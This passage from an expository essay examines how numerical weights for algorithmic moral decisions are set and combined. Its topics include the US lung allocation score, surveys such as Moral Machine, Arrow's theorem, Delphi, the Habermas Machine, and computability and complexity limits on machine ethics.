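| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Age group | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Biological disadvantages | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donation | none | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Distance and efficiency | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

For lungs from adult donors, the old rules put patients under 12 behind older patients in the same zone. The new score gives every patient under 18 extra points, a reversal that the row for age doesn't show.

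### Exchange rates

Percentages make it hard to tell how a weight will affect a patient. An exchange rate, the amount of one feature that is worth as much as a given amount of another, is easier to understand. OPTN's lung committee looked at exchange rates in October 2020, after its members had done the same exercise as the public (OPTN, 2020, meeting summary).

The public's answers implied that one day less of expected life on the waiting list should count as much as 0.9 extra days after a transplant. The committee's answers implied 2.8 days, which gave urgency more weight than the old score's 2 days. Both groups differed more from the old rules on distance. Under those rules, one day less of expected life on the waiting list counted about as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The public's answers implied 27 nautical miles and the committee's 47, at least for distances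 long enough to require a flight.

One member found these distances unsettling and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Another reported that some patients had found the exercise stressful because they felt they were playing God. Staff had considered asking people to choose between descriptions of patients, as the kidney researchers did, but thought that method worked less well when patients were answering. Pairwise comparison is simple enough for many people to complete, but they can express a strong preference for urgency over distance without learning how much farther donated lungs would travel as a result.

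The meaning of "survival" changed after people had answered. The exercise asked about survival in the first year after a transplant, but the final policy uses survival over the first five years. Committee members told OPTN staff that they would have answered differently about long-term survival, and several participants in the public exercise commented that one year was too short. These comments support using the longer period, but they don't establish how much weight five-year survival should have.

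The final policy also sets how much one value counts against another. At launch, patients got 5 points for each year they could expect to live after the transplant, up to five years. Being a child earned 20 points, as much as four of those years, and having been a living donor earned 5, as much as one. Someone who thinks four years is too many can object to that specific number, which would have been difficult under the old rules.

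### From the answers to the policy

The committee did not simply adopt the public's weights. Miller and Alcorn told the board that the community wanted urgency and survival to each make up about a quarter of the score. Alcorn's earlier report gives 18 and 19 percent when all groups have an equal say. Averaging the answers differently might explain the gap, but the gap still weakens the claim that the public chose these two weights.

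Participants had favoured a weight of around 12 percent for past living donors, but the committee chose 5 percent because such patients very rarely need lungs and because the urgency score should already reflect any harm the donation did to their health. To set the weight for children, the committee used an analysis by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who ran many simulations with different weights. Children's access to transplants improved as this weight rose to between 10 and 20 percent and changed little above that. The committee chose 20 percent to be cautious.

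The committee relied on simulations in *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) to choose the weights for urgency, survival and distance. The simulations applied the old rules and six new sets of weights to patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. In the simulations, 435 patients died waiting under the old rules, compared with 260 when distance counted for 10 percent and urgency and survival had equal weights. When urgency had twice the weight of survival, 231 died.

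The committee chose equal weights. In the simulations, these gave more transplants to the patients with the best long-term prospects, but also led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list than the double weight did. Miller and Alcorn add that equal weights produced the best combined survival before and after transplant. But someone who cares most about rescuing patients in immediate danger could accept all these figures and still prefer the double weight.

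Some members of the public wanted survival after transplant to count for less because it is harder to predict. The five-year model had a C-statistic of 59.3 percent, which means it correctly ordered two patients by outcome about 59 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent. The one-year model scored 60.6 percent. The committee replied that one-year survival barely distinguished between patients, since about 90 percent of them live that long, and it kept the equal weights. A quarter of the score therefore depended on a prediction not much better than chance, though using a weak prediction may still be better than ignoring survival after transplant.

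### What happened to blood type

A feature's weight sets the most points it can contribute, and the rating scale determines how many of those points each patient gets. The policy gives blood type, height and antibodies 5 points each and rates all three on the same steep curve, according to the share of donors a patient cannot accept. Miller and Alcorn argue that this curve turns an ethical question about the three features into one of "objective and measurable medical criteria". The share of unsuitable donors is measurable, but the steepness of the curve was a choice the committee made because it thought the hardest patients to match deserved the most help.

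That choice affected patients with blood type O, who are the hardest to match by blood type. They can still accept about half of all donors, so on a steep curve they earned less than half of the 5 points. Judging by the simulations, this would be plenty. Valapour and colleagues predicted that transplants for type O patients would rise from 1.54 per patient-year of waiting to between 1.84 and 1.93. According to the MIT analysis, a weight above 10 percent could leave patients with types A and AB worse off than the others.

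After the new system started in March 2023, type O patients received transplants at a lower rate than before. The simulation had predicted a change in the wrong direction, and only monitoring of actual transplants revealed the error. Valapour and colleagues had warned that their simulations might not predict outcomes for future patients. In September, OPTN changed the blood-type scale to give type O patients more points.

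Monitoring also led OPTN to raise distance's weight from 10 to 15 percent of the total in November 2025. OPTN cut the other weights in proportion, so the exchange rates among them stayed the same. Being a child, for example, is still worth four years of expected survival. But distance now counts about 59 percent more against every other feature than before, assuming the scales have not changed.

### Weights inferred from past decisions

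Researchers can infer weights from decisions an institution has already made, instead of asking people for them. Stewart and colleagues did this with the rankings that the old lung rules produced in 2018. For adult donors, they had 6,466 rankings averaging about 400 patients each. They looked for the weights on medical need, age, distance and blood type that best reproduced the order of the patients.

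The fitted scores matched the real rankings closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Under these scores, being 143 nautical miles further from the donor could cancel a patient's 25-point advantage in lung allocation score. Few people would probably have defended this trade-off if asked about it directly, and no participant group in the 2020 exercise came close to giving distance so much importance.

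The 81 percent share for distance depends partly on the range of distances used. The researchers compared the best and worst values of each feature in the data, and the most distant patient was 4,415 nautical miles from the donor. Few hospitals would accept lungs from that far away. With a maximum of 1,000 miles, the share drops to about 48 percent, although the exchange rates stay the same. People who compare percentages from different scoring systems should therefore check the range of each scale first.

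Inference helps show what an institution has been doing. OPTN used the results as a baseline for comparing the existing trade-offs with the ones people wanted, but the results cannot justify continuing the practice. Stewart and colleagues warn that the inferred weights need not reflect what policymakers intended, because the old classes made the trade-offs hard to see. The method also gives no weight to anything the old rules ignored. Height and antibodies played no part in the 2018 rankings, so data from that year could not show how much they ought to count.

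A computer at least applied the old rules for allocating lungs in the same way every time. Weights inferred from a hospital committee's decisions would also carry over the committee's prejudices, as a model of a surgeon's judgements carries over the surgeon's.

### Weights learned from published cases

A third source of weights is ethicists' judgement. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe METHAD, a hospital advisory program they trained and tested on 69 published cases. Doctors often bring such cases to an ethics committee, for example when a patient refuses a treatment that would probably help.

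METHAD starts from three standard principles of medical ethics: doing good for the patient, avoiding harm, and respecting the patient's autonomy. It leaves out a fourth standard principle, justice, so it is not designed for questions such as who should get a scarce organ. The program represents a case as a network in which medical facts and principles influence one another and, finally, a recommendation for or against a treatment. A learning procedure adjusts the strength, or weight, of each influence until the recommendations come close to the published verdicts.

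Unlike a plain weighted sum, the network can represent some of the ways in which the effect of one consideration depends on the others. This requires more weights, and 69 cases are not many to learn them from. Several sets of weights might fit those cases about equally well but produce different verdicts for a new patient.

Published cases have an advantage over surveys and past allocations because ethicists usually give reasons for their verdicts, and other ethicists can criticise them in print. This gives some reason to think the verdicts are better than quick answers to a questionnaire. But authors and editors choose cases that are instructive, so the cases are a poor sample of what happens on a ward. Other ethicists might also have decided the same cases differently, so someone has to choose whose verdicts the program learns from.

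## Combining the moral judgements of many people

A designer who doesn't want to choose between ethicists could ask the public instead. This requires social aggregation, which means combining many people's judgements or preferences into one choice.

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that combining many people's judgements would avoid having to choose a moral theory. Philosophers have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, so nobody can give a programmer an agreed set. But people who disagree about principles can still say what they would do in a particular case, and software can combine their answers.

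### Asking the public about car crashes

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the idea on self-driving cars. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website where visitors judge imaginary crashes in which a car's brakes have failed and it must sacrifice one of two groups. In one dilemma, the car can hit pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, or kill its passengers, including a male executive, an elderly woman and a girl. The researchers used more than 18 million choices by 1.3 million people to build a decision system in four steps.

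1. They described every outcome by 23 features, such as whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them belong to each of 20 types.
2. For each visitor, a program found the weights that best explained that person's choices.
3. The researchers averaged the 1.3 million sets of weights into a single set.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, its software scores each option with the average weights and picks the highest.

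The model of each visitor is a weighted sum with some randomness added, since people don't always choose consistently. If β stands for the visitor's weights, and x and z for the features of two outcomes, the probability that the visitor prefers x is:

P(x over z) = Φ(β·(x − z))

The expression in brackets is the difference between the two weighted sums, and Φ uses the bell curve to convert it into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent, and a difference of 1 gives about 84 percent.

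Noothigattu and colleagues prove that picking the option with the highest score amounts to holding a kind of election. The voters in this election all have the average weights and differ only because of the randomness. The option with the highest score wins, or ties for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so the designer doesn't have to choose one. However, real visitors have different weights, and in an election among their 1.3 million separate models, different rules could produce different winners.

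### What the accuracy figure measures

Noothigattu and colleagues used 3,000 test dilemmas to compare the choice made with the average weights to the winner of an election among the visitors' individual models. They report an accuracy, meaning the share of dilemmas in which the two agreed, of 98.2 percent when the car has two options and 95.1 percent when it has ten. This measures how little the system loses by averaging. The accuracy could be just as high if the models misrepresented the visitors or the choices were morally terrible.

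The models of individual visitors may well be poor, since each visitor made only about 14 comparisons. In a test with artificial voters whose true weights the researchers knew, models picked the right collective winner 84.3 percent of the time after learning from 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent after learning from 100. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, adds that the website resembles a game, so some visitors may have been bored or not taken it seriously.

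Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual judgements to cancel out across so many people. Averaging can cancel random errors, but not a prejudice that most participants share. The researchers also acknowledge doubts about the dilemmas' features, which include gender and profession but leave out the probability and degree of harm. They meant the system only for dilemmas that a self-driving car cannot avoid and the law does not settle.

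### Survey weights in a kidney exchange

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gave public opinion a smaller role. In a kidney exchange, several combinations of donor swaps may produce the same number of transplants. The paper used people's judgements only to break such ties.

Researchers first asked 100 people which features of patients should count, and kept the three most popular kinds. They then showed 289 other people every pairing of eight fictional patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had been a light or heavy drinker before diagnosis, and either had skin cancer in remission or had no other major health problem. Respondents chose the young, light-drinking patient without cancer in 94 percent of that patient's pairings, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with cancer in 6.4 percent of theirs.

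The researchers gave each patient a score. If two patients have scores p and q, the model predicts that a respondent will pick the first with probability p/(p + q). The most popular patient scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer scored 0.236, so the model predicts that about 81 percent of people would choose the patient without skin cancer.

The program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. Among the combinations of transplants that reach that number, it picks the one with the highest total score. It would never reduce the number of transplants to help a preferred patient, because the survey included no choices between, for example, two patients of one kind and three of another.

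In simulations of five years of matching, the exchange matched about 62 percent of patients whether or not it used the scores to break ties. Every type of patient had roughly the same chance without the scores, but when they were used, the most popular type received a match nearly twice as often as the least popular. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs who were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB.

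Noothigattu and colleagues object to using the scores as a measure of social benefit. If 90 percent of people would save a young patient before an old one, it doesn't follow that saving the young one is nine times as valuable. Freedman and colleagues anticipated the problem and tried evenly spaced weights that kept the patients in the same order, and the matches barely changed. This answers the objection for their program, but it also suggests that a narrow public preference could affect patients about as much as an overwhelming one.

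Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real exchange. The respondents were online workers, and the researchers think doctors, patients and donors should help set the weights.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that a certain kind of ideal method for combining opinions does not exist. In the theorem's standard form, there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, with at least two. Each voter ranks the options, and a rule turns these rankings into one consistent collective ranking. No such rule can meet all of the following conditions.

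- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if every voter ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of two options depends only on how the voters order those two.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose preference between any two options always prevails, whatever everyone else prefers.

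The Borda count, which gives options points according to their place in each voter's ranking, fails the independence condition. An example from Noothigattu and colleagues can be adapted to transplants. Half of a committee ranks five patients A, B, C, D, E, and the other half ranks them D, E, A, B, C. Each ballot gives 4 points for first place, down to 0 for last. Counting one ballot from each half, A beats D by 6 points to 5 and wins. If B and C leave the list, the rankings become A, D, E and D, E, A. First place is now worth 2 points, and D beats A by 3 points to 2. The winner changes even though everyone ranked B and C below A and nobody changed their mind about A and D.

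Collective choice is still possible despite Arrow's theorem. With only two options, majority voting meets all of the theorem's conditions. It can also work with more options if people's preferences have a suitable structure. For example, if the options are levels of spending and each voter prefers levels nearer to their own ideal, an odd number of voters can rank the levels consistently by majority vote.

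The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone. Noothigattu and colleagues' average uses numerical weights, and each option's score depends only on its own features, so removing a third option can't reverse the order of the other two. But using this average means assuming that a unit on one person's scale equals a unit on another's. In a model of this kind, people who answer consistently tend to get larger weights than people who waver, so they may have more influence on the average.

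### Consistent people, inconsistent majority

Combining yes-or-no judgements can also go wrong. Suppose three members of a hospital panel agree that a patient should have a treatment if and only if it would be effective and the patient has consented.

| | Effective | Consented | So treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Panellist 2 | yes | no | no |
| Panellist 3 | no | yes | no |
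| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each panellist's judgements are consistent, but the majority judgements conflict. Most panellists hold that the treatment is effective, most hold that the patient has consented, and most hold that the patient should not have it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee consistent and complete collective judgements if it accepts every consistent set of individual judgements and treats all people and all propositions alike.

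The patient gets the treatment if the panel votes on the two reasons and derives the conclusion from them, but not if it votes only on the conclusion. Voting on the reasons gives the panel a justification it can publish, but imposes a result that two of the three members reject. It also tempts panellist 2 to block the treatment by falsely saying that it is ineffective.

A program trained only on people's verdicts has no data on their reasons. It can only combine the verdicts, so the contradiction never arises, but the patient cannot learn from it which reasons the majority accepted.

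### The choices that come before the vote

Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues in *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence* that designers must make three ethical choices before they can consult society.

Designers must decide whose views count, a question called standing. Moral Machine counted people who happened to visit a website. A designer could also try to represent children, future generations or animals, and would have to decide whether to include people with cruel views. Designers must also decide how to measure views, since a quick choice between two pictures may differ from what the same person would say after an hour's discussion. They must then decide how to combine the views. When OPTN averaged the answers to its lung exercise, it gave each group of participants an equal say, so a member of a small group counted for more than a member of a large one.

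Software cannot make these choices by surveying society, because a survey already requires decisions about whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Baum concludes that society has no single overall moral view for a machine to discover. This seems right, and it weakens the case for treating public surveys as morally neutral. Such surveys can still be useful, since a designer who starts from a moral theory must also decide whether animals and future generations count.

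Designers also need to know what they will use the combined answer for. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that preferences are facts about people, and that we can't work out what is right from those facts alone. If a culture places less value on members of a minority, an accurate summary of its preferences will reflect that.

Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two purposes the combined answer might serve. It might be a compromise, like a holiday plan for two people when one wants to ski and the other wants to snorkel. The plan needs to be fair to both, but beyond that there is no correct answer for it to match. Or the combined answer might be an estimate of what is right, with people's judgements as evidence, just as two people's conflicting beliefs about whether a cinema is open are evidence of whether it is.

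These purposes call for different designs. A compromise gives everyone affected a say, even if some of them are badly informed. Someone looking for evidence would give more weight to reliable judges and would worry about errors that many people share. Robinson thinks moral disagreement does not make either approach the obvious choice, and that designers should compare the moral risks of each. Neither approach fully answers the objection about prejudice, because a fair procedure can produce an unjust result and consulting more people does not remove a prejudice they share.

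### How averaging treats a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows that if software averages people's weights, a group with 30 percent of the population gets its way in less than 30 percent of disputes. One might expect a fair compromise to give the group its way in about 30 percent.

They consider a population of two groups, each of which is unanimous, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of fixed length. The larger the angle between the arrows, the more pairs of options the groups disagree about. At 90 degrees they disagree about half of all pairs. If φ is the angle and α is the minority's share of the population, their model implies that the minority wins this share of the disputed cases:

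(1/φ) × arctan[α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)]

A 30 percent minority wins a smaller share of disputes when the groups disagree about more pairs. It wins almost 30 percent if they disagree about one pair in six, about 26 percent if they disagree about half of all pairs, and 12.5 percent if they disagree about five pairs in six.

These figures assume that everyone is honest. Feffer and colleagues prove that if people misreport their weights to influence the average, the majority can always cancel out the minority's report and make the average match its own true preferences. In any stable outcome, where neither group could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. If the groups are nearly equal in size and almost directly opposed, there may be no stable outcome. Anonymous visitors to a website probably know too little about one another to misreport strategically, but hospitals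 responding to a published proposal for organ allocation might know enough.

Feffer and colleagues also consider taking the median of each weight instead of the average. This removes the incentive to lie in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Another option is to pick one person at random and apply that person's preferences. This gives the minority a chance proportional to its size, and nobody gains by lying. But critics say it depends too much on luck. A single draw would settle the policy for everyone, and with a new draw for each case, two similar patients could get different treatment.

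To keep the analysis simple, Feffer and colleagues assume that groups are unanimous. Real groups are not, but the researchers believe that the problems persist in more complicated populations. They recommend giving people with conflicting values a chance to talk to one another as well as vote.

### Delphi and the limits of an average

Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, answers moral questions in ordinary language. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing a bear to please your child is bad. Its developers, Liwei Jiang and colleagues, trained a language model on about 1.7 million examples, most of them short descriptions paired with people's judgements. Training made the recorded answers more probable, which combined the judgements without a model of each person or an explicit vote.

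Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, examined where the judgements used to train Delphi came from. Its developers had merged five datasets, three of which drew wholly or largely on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Paid online workers supplied the judgements, and where their backgrounds are known, they were overwhelmingly white and American. Some of Delphi's answers weren't about morality. For example, it said "It's bad" about drinking soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is unwise but hardly immoral.

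Better data could fix those problems, but Talat and colleagues also object to the whole project. They argue that such a program can, at best, reproduce the results of a poll of one population at one time. Moral views develop as people argue, dissent and abandon norms they used to accept, and an average of existing opinions cannot replace this process. Reformers usually start in the minority, so a program trained on public opinion before a successful reform would probably have advised against it.

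In a 2025 journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. They acknowledge its limited cultural awareness and its biases, and explore a hybrid that adds explicit moral principles to the learned judgements.

Describing Delphi's output as a prediction answers part of the criticism, since people don't generally object to opinion polls for replacing debate. But Talat and colleagues had already argued that giving users a verdict that an act is wrong is prescriptive, even if the program's developers call it descriptive. The wording of the answer matters because a user who reads "Seventy percent of respondents thought this was wrong" is more likely to ask about the other 30 percent than one who reads "It's wrong".

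### Software that supports debate

Software could instead help people debate. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built for this purpose and tested with more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

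1. Each member of a group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings to hold a simulated election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
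5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members rank those.

The simulated election combines many voters' preferences, so Arrow's theorem applies to it. The researchers chose a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, but no rule based on rankings can meet all of Arrow's conditions.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups and chose one member of each at random to act as mediator. They paid mediators a bonus for writing popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were amateurs, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a professional. Independent raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the group's opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

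In other groups, the researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. After using the system, groups scored about 8 points higher on average. In one set, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. Agreement didn't rise in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Views also converged when participants preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, which suggests that the change came from mediation rather than anything specific to AI.

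The system treated minorities better than one might expect from Feffer and colleagues' analysis of averaging. The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. The researchers estimated from the text that its opinions had 29 percent of the influence on the first statement and 36 percent on the revised one. But people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, so discussion can enlarge the majority even when the statement includes the minority's concerns.

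Tessler and colleagues also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to reflect the UK population. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that a political slant in the machine's statements had caused the shifts. However, the assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on a mistake.

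*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, responds that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. Tessler and colleagues accept that private exchanges with a machine give people less chance to build relationships or read one another's expressions. A later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, warns that if the system is worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, the simulated election will represent them less accurately, even though it counts everyone's ranking equally.

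The essay also explains that some help would be welcome because public consultation can be slow. Consultation on the US rules for allocating kidneys led to a widely praised new algorithm but took 20 years. The Habermas Machine can draft a statement in seconds. But the experiments so far have tested whether people endorse a statement, which is easier than agreeing on an allocation rule. Five people could all endorse a statement that children deserve some priority for transplants and still disagree about how many points a child should get.

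## Computing a moral theory, or several at once

Designers turn to public opinion partly because philosophers have not agreed on a moral theory. Even if they agreed on one and a public body wanted software to apply it, the theory's principles might conflict, there might be no procedure that applies them to every case, or the procedure might take too long to be useful.

### Conflicting principles about populations

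Some public decisions, such as those on climate policy and the funding of fertility treatment, affect how many people will ever live as well as how well they live. To rank the options, a program has to compare populations of different sizes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no ranking of populations can meet certain sets of plausible conditions. One of the theorems uses four conditions. In these, "welfare" means how well a life goes for the person living it, and a life with positive welfare is worth living.

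- Quality: there is some population of people with excellent lives that is at least as good as any population, however large, of people whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: if everyone in a population becomes better off, and extra people with lives worth living join them, the result is at least as good as before.
- Inequality aversion: for any group of well-off people, there is some larger number of badly off people such that it would be at least as good if everyone in both groups had the same low welfare, provided this is higher than the badly off had before.
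- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, then the equal population is better.

To see the conflict, suppose the excellent population in the quality condition is a million people with a welfare of 100. Raising them all to 101 and adding 99 million people with a welfare of 1 gives a population that is at least as good, by dominance addition. Dividing the same total welfare equally gives all 100 million people a welfare of 2, which is at least as good again, by inequality aversion. If 99 million extra people are too few for that condition to apply, one can add more. Raising everyone to 3 is then better, by egalitarian dominance. The result is a huge population with lives barely worth living that is better than the excellent one, which the quality condition rules out.

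A program that ranks populations must therefore give something up. If it adds up everyone's welfare, it gives up quality, because a total of 300 million is more than a total of 100 million. If it averages welfare, it gives up dominance addition, because the average falls from 100 to 2 at the first step. The program would then advise against a policy that benefits everyone alive and creates 99 million lives worth living. It could also give up the assumption that "at least as good" carries over from one step to the next, but then its advice might depend on the order in which it compared the options.

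The theorem applies to anyone who ranks populations, including a committee. A committee can avoid choosing which of the theorem's conditions to break by never stating its principles, but a programmer has to choose before the program can run. Many public decisions don't raise the problem. Ranking patients for lung transplants, for instance, hardly affects how many people will be born.

### A question no program can always answer

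A consistent theory may still be impossible to apply in every case. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives an example. An engineer with a criminal past delivers software to control railway switches. It may contain a hidden instruction that, on a certain date or after certain signals, will send a train onto a track where people are working. She hands over the complete code. A robot must detain her while it checks the code, then release her if the software is harmless or keep holding her if it is malicious. One choice is clearly right, and the code contains all the information needed to identify it, but no program can make the right choice for every piece of software she might have written.

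The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

1. Suppose that a program called Checker always answers correctly.
2. Use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the code of any program and asks Checker whether that program would stop if it received its own code as input. If Checker answers yes, Contrary runs forever. If Checker answers no, Contrary stops.
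3. Give Contrary its own code. If it stops, Checker must have answered yes, so Contrary runs forever. If it runs forever, Checker must have answered no, so Contrary stops.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so Checker cannot exist.

Englert and colleagues then turn halting problems into railway problems. For any program and input, one can write switch software that receives a string of signals, runs the program on that input for as many steps as there are signals, and misdirects the train only if the program stops within those steps. Some string of signals will cause a crash if, and only if, the original program eventually stops. A robot that could always recognise malicious switch software could therefore solve the halting problem. Knowing that the switch software always finishes quickly doesn't help the robot, because it would have to consider infinitely many possible strings of signals.

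So every checking program fails on some software, either by giving a wrong answer or by never giving one. But the theorem doesn't show that any particular piece of software is impossible to check. For example, a program without open-ended loops always stops. A real computer also has limited memory, so in principle one could examine every state it can reach, although there may be too many to examine in practice.

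Regulators can also shift the burden of proof to manufacturers. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a specification of what the software should do and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets it. Checking a finished proof is routine and always ends. However, regulators would have to reject some harmless software because its makers could not find a proof.

The difficulty in the railway example is factual. Everyone agrees that the robot should release an innocent engineer, but the robot cannot always find out whether she is innocent. A transplant program that scores a few hundred patients with a fixed formula never has to answer such a question. The result matters more to anyone who wants a guarantee that a complicated program will behave well in every situation. Englert and colleagues worry that governments might cite it to excuse crimes by autonomous weapons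 as provably unavoidable. That would be a bad excuse, because the theorem does not show that the right choice was impossible to compute in that particular case.

### Problems that take too long

A computer could solve other moral problems if it had enough time. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines how quickly the work grows as such problems get larger. He begins with consequentialism, the view that what people ought to do depends only on the value of the consequences, and at first assumes that the program can look up the consequences of any action.

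Suppose a health department has a list of possible measures against an epidemic. To find the best single measure, the program needs one look-up per measure. But measures can interfere with each other, as when a curfew keeps people away from vaccination clinics, so the program can't value a combination by adding up the values of its measures. If the department can adopt any number of measures, the program has to look up every combination. With 30 measures there are more than a billion combinations, and each further measure doubles the number. If the order of the measures matters too, there are nearly ten million possible plans with only ten measures.

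Computer scientists sort problems into classes by the time or memory they require.

- P contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Researchers usually call these problems tractable.
- NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if it cannot find one quickly. It may be easy to confirm that a particular set of measures meets a target, for example, but hard to discover such a set.
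- Co-NP contains problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "no", such as a counterexample.
- PSPACE contains problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes.

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case. An undecidable problem, such as the halting problem, has no method that solves every case, even with unlimited time.

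The table gives some of the results that Stenseke reports. Those for checking plans come from a 2020 study by Lindner and colleagues.

| Problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find the best single action when the consequences are known | tractable |
| Calculate the exact probability of an outcome in a network of causes | NP-hard |
| Find the best strategy for a limited period with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete |
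| Find the best strategy for an unlimited period with incomplete information | undecidable |
| Check whether a plan breaks a duty about actions | tractable |
| Check whether a plan respects a principle of avoiding harm | co-NP-complete |
| Check whether a plan is right according to utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete |

Approximation does not always help. Even estimating the probabilities in a network of causes is NP-hard in general, although it becomes tractable if the network has a simple structure or contains no extreme probabilities. The real causes may not meet either condition.

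Duties look much easier to compute, but only because the program is given the answers to some hard questions, such as which acts count as harming or deceiving people. With those answers, it can quickly search a plan for forbidden acts. Stenseke's version of the Golden Rule, the principle that people should treat others as they would like to be treated, has the same weakness. Checking two actions against five preferences of each of 8 billion people would take 80 billion steps, which a modern computer can manage, but finding out what those people prefer would be much harder.

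Stenseke treats virtue ethics, which is about having a good character, as a learning problem, since people develop their character through experience. The relevant measure of difficulty is then the number of examples a learner needs. There is no limit to how unrepresentative training examples can be, so a program might learn from many cases of kindness in hospitals and still misjudge what kindness requires in a prison.

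Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is plausible if "perfect" means guaranteed to find the best option in every case. But these complexity classes describe the hardest cases of a problem, and the cases people face may be easier. Programs for kidney exchanges, for example, find the largest possible number of transplants despite the vast number of possible swaps. Many consequentialists also regard their theory as a standard for judging actions and recommend simpler rules for everyday decisions.

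### Limits that people share

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) argue in *Bounded Morality* that any finite agent, human or artificial, must divide limited resources such as time and memory between breadth and depth. Breadth is how much of the situation the agent represents: the people and other beings that matter, and how they affect each other. Depth is how many steps ahead the agent traces consequences.

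An official deciding whether to close a school might think of the pupils as one group, which saves effort but means she must treat them all alike. She could consider disabled pupils separately, but then she would also have to consider how the two groups affect each other. Adding a third group can raise the number of these effects from two to six. In a fixed amount of time, she can look at more groups or further into the future, but not both. On this account, two officials with the same values can disagree because one has considered more people and the other has looked further ahead.

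Kanwal and colleagues measure the effect of these shortcuts as moral regret, which is how much worse an agent's approximate evaluation is expected to be than that of an ideal agent who represents everything and reasons without limit. A fair test would therefore compare a program's regret with that of a committee that has the same resources, because having some regret is not enough reason to reject the program.

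This is a good reply to anyone who treats complexity as a reason to prefer human judges, since committees can't find the best option in every case either. But having the same kind of limits does not mean making equally good decisions, and a program that can calculate further may have less information about the people involved. Nobody can measure moral regret directly in a hard case, because that would require the ideal agent's answer. The definition also treats an action's value as the sum of welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. Someone who believes in strict duties would not accept that as the ideal, although Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular theory.

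They also suggest that software should extend its moral reasoning as its capacity grows, instead of imitating human judgements that reflect human limits. The hybrid method for kidneys imitates such judgements and then corrects them. Software that goes beyond human judgements needs another source of values, and people disagree about which theory should supply them.

### Hedging between theories

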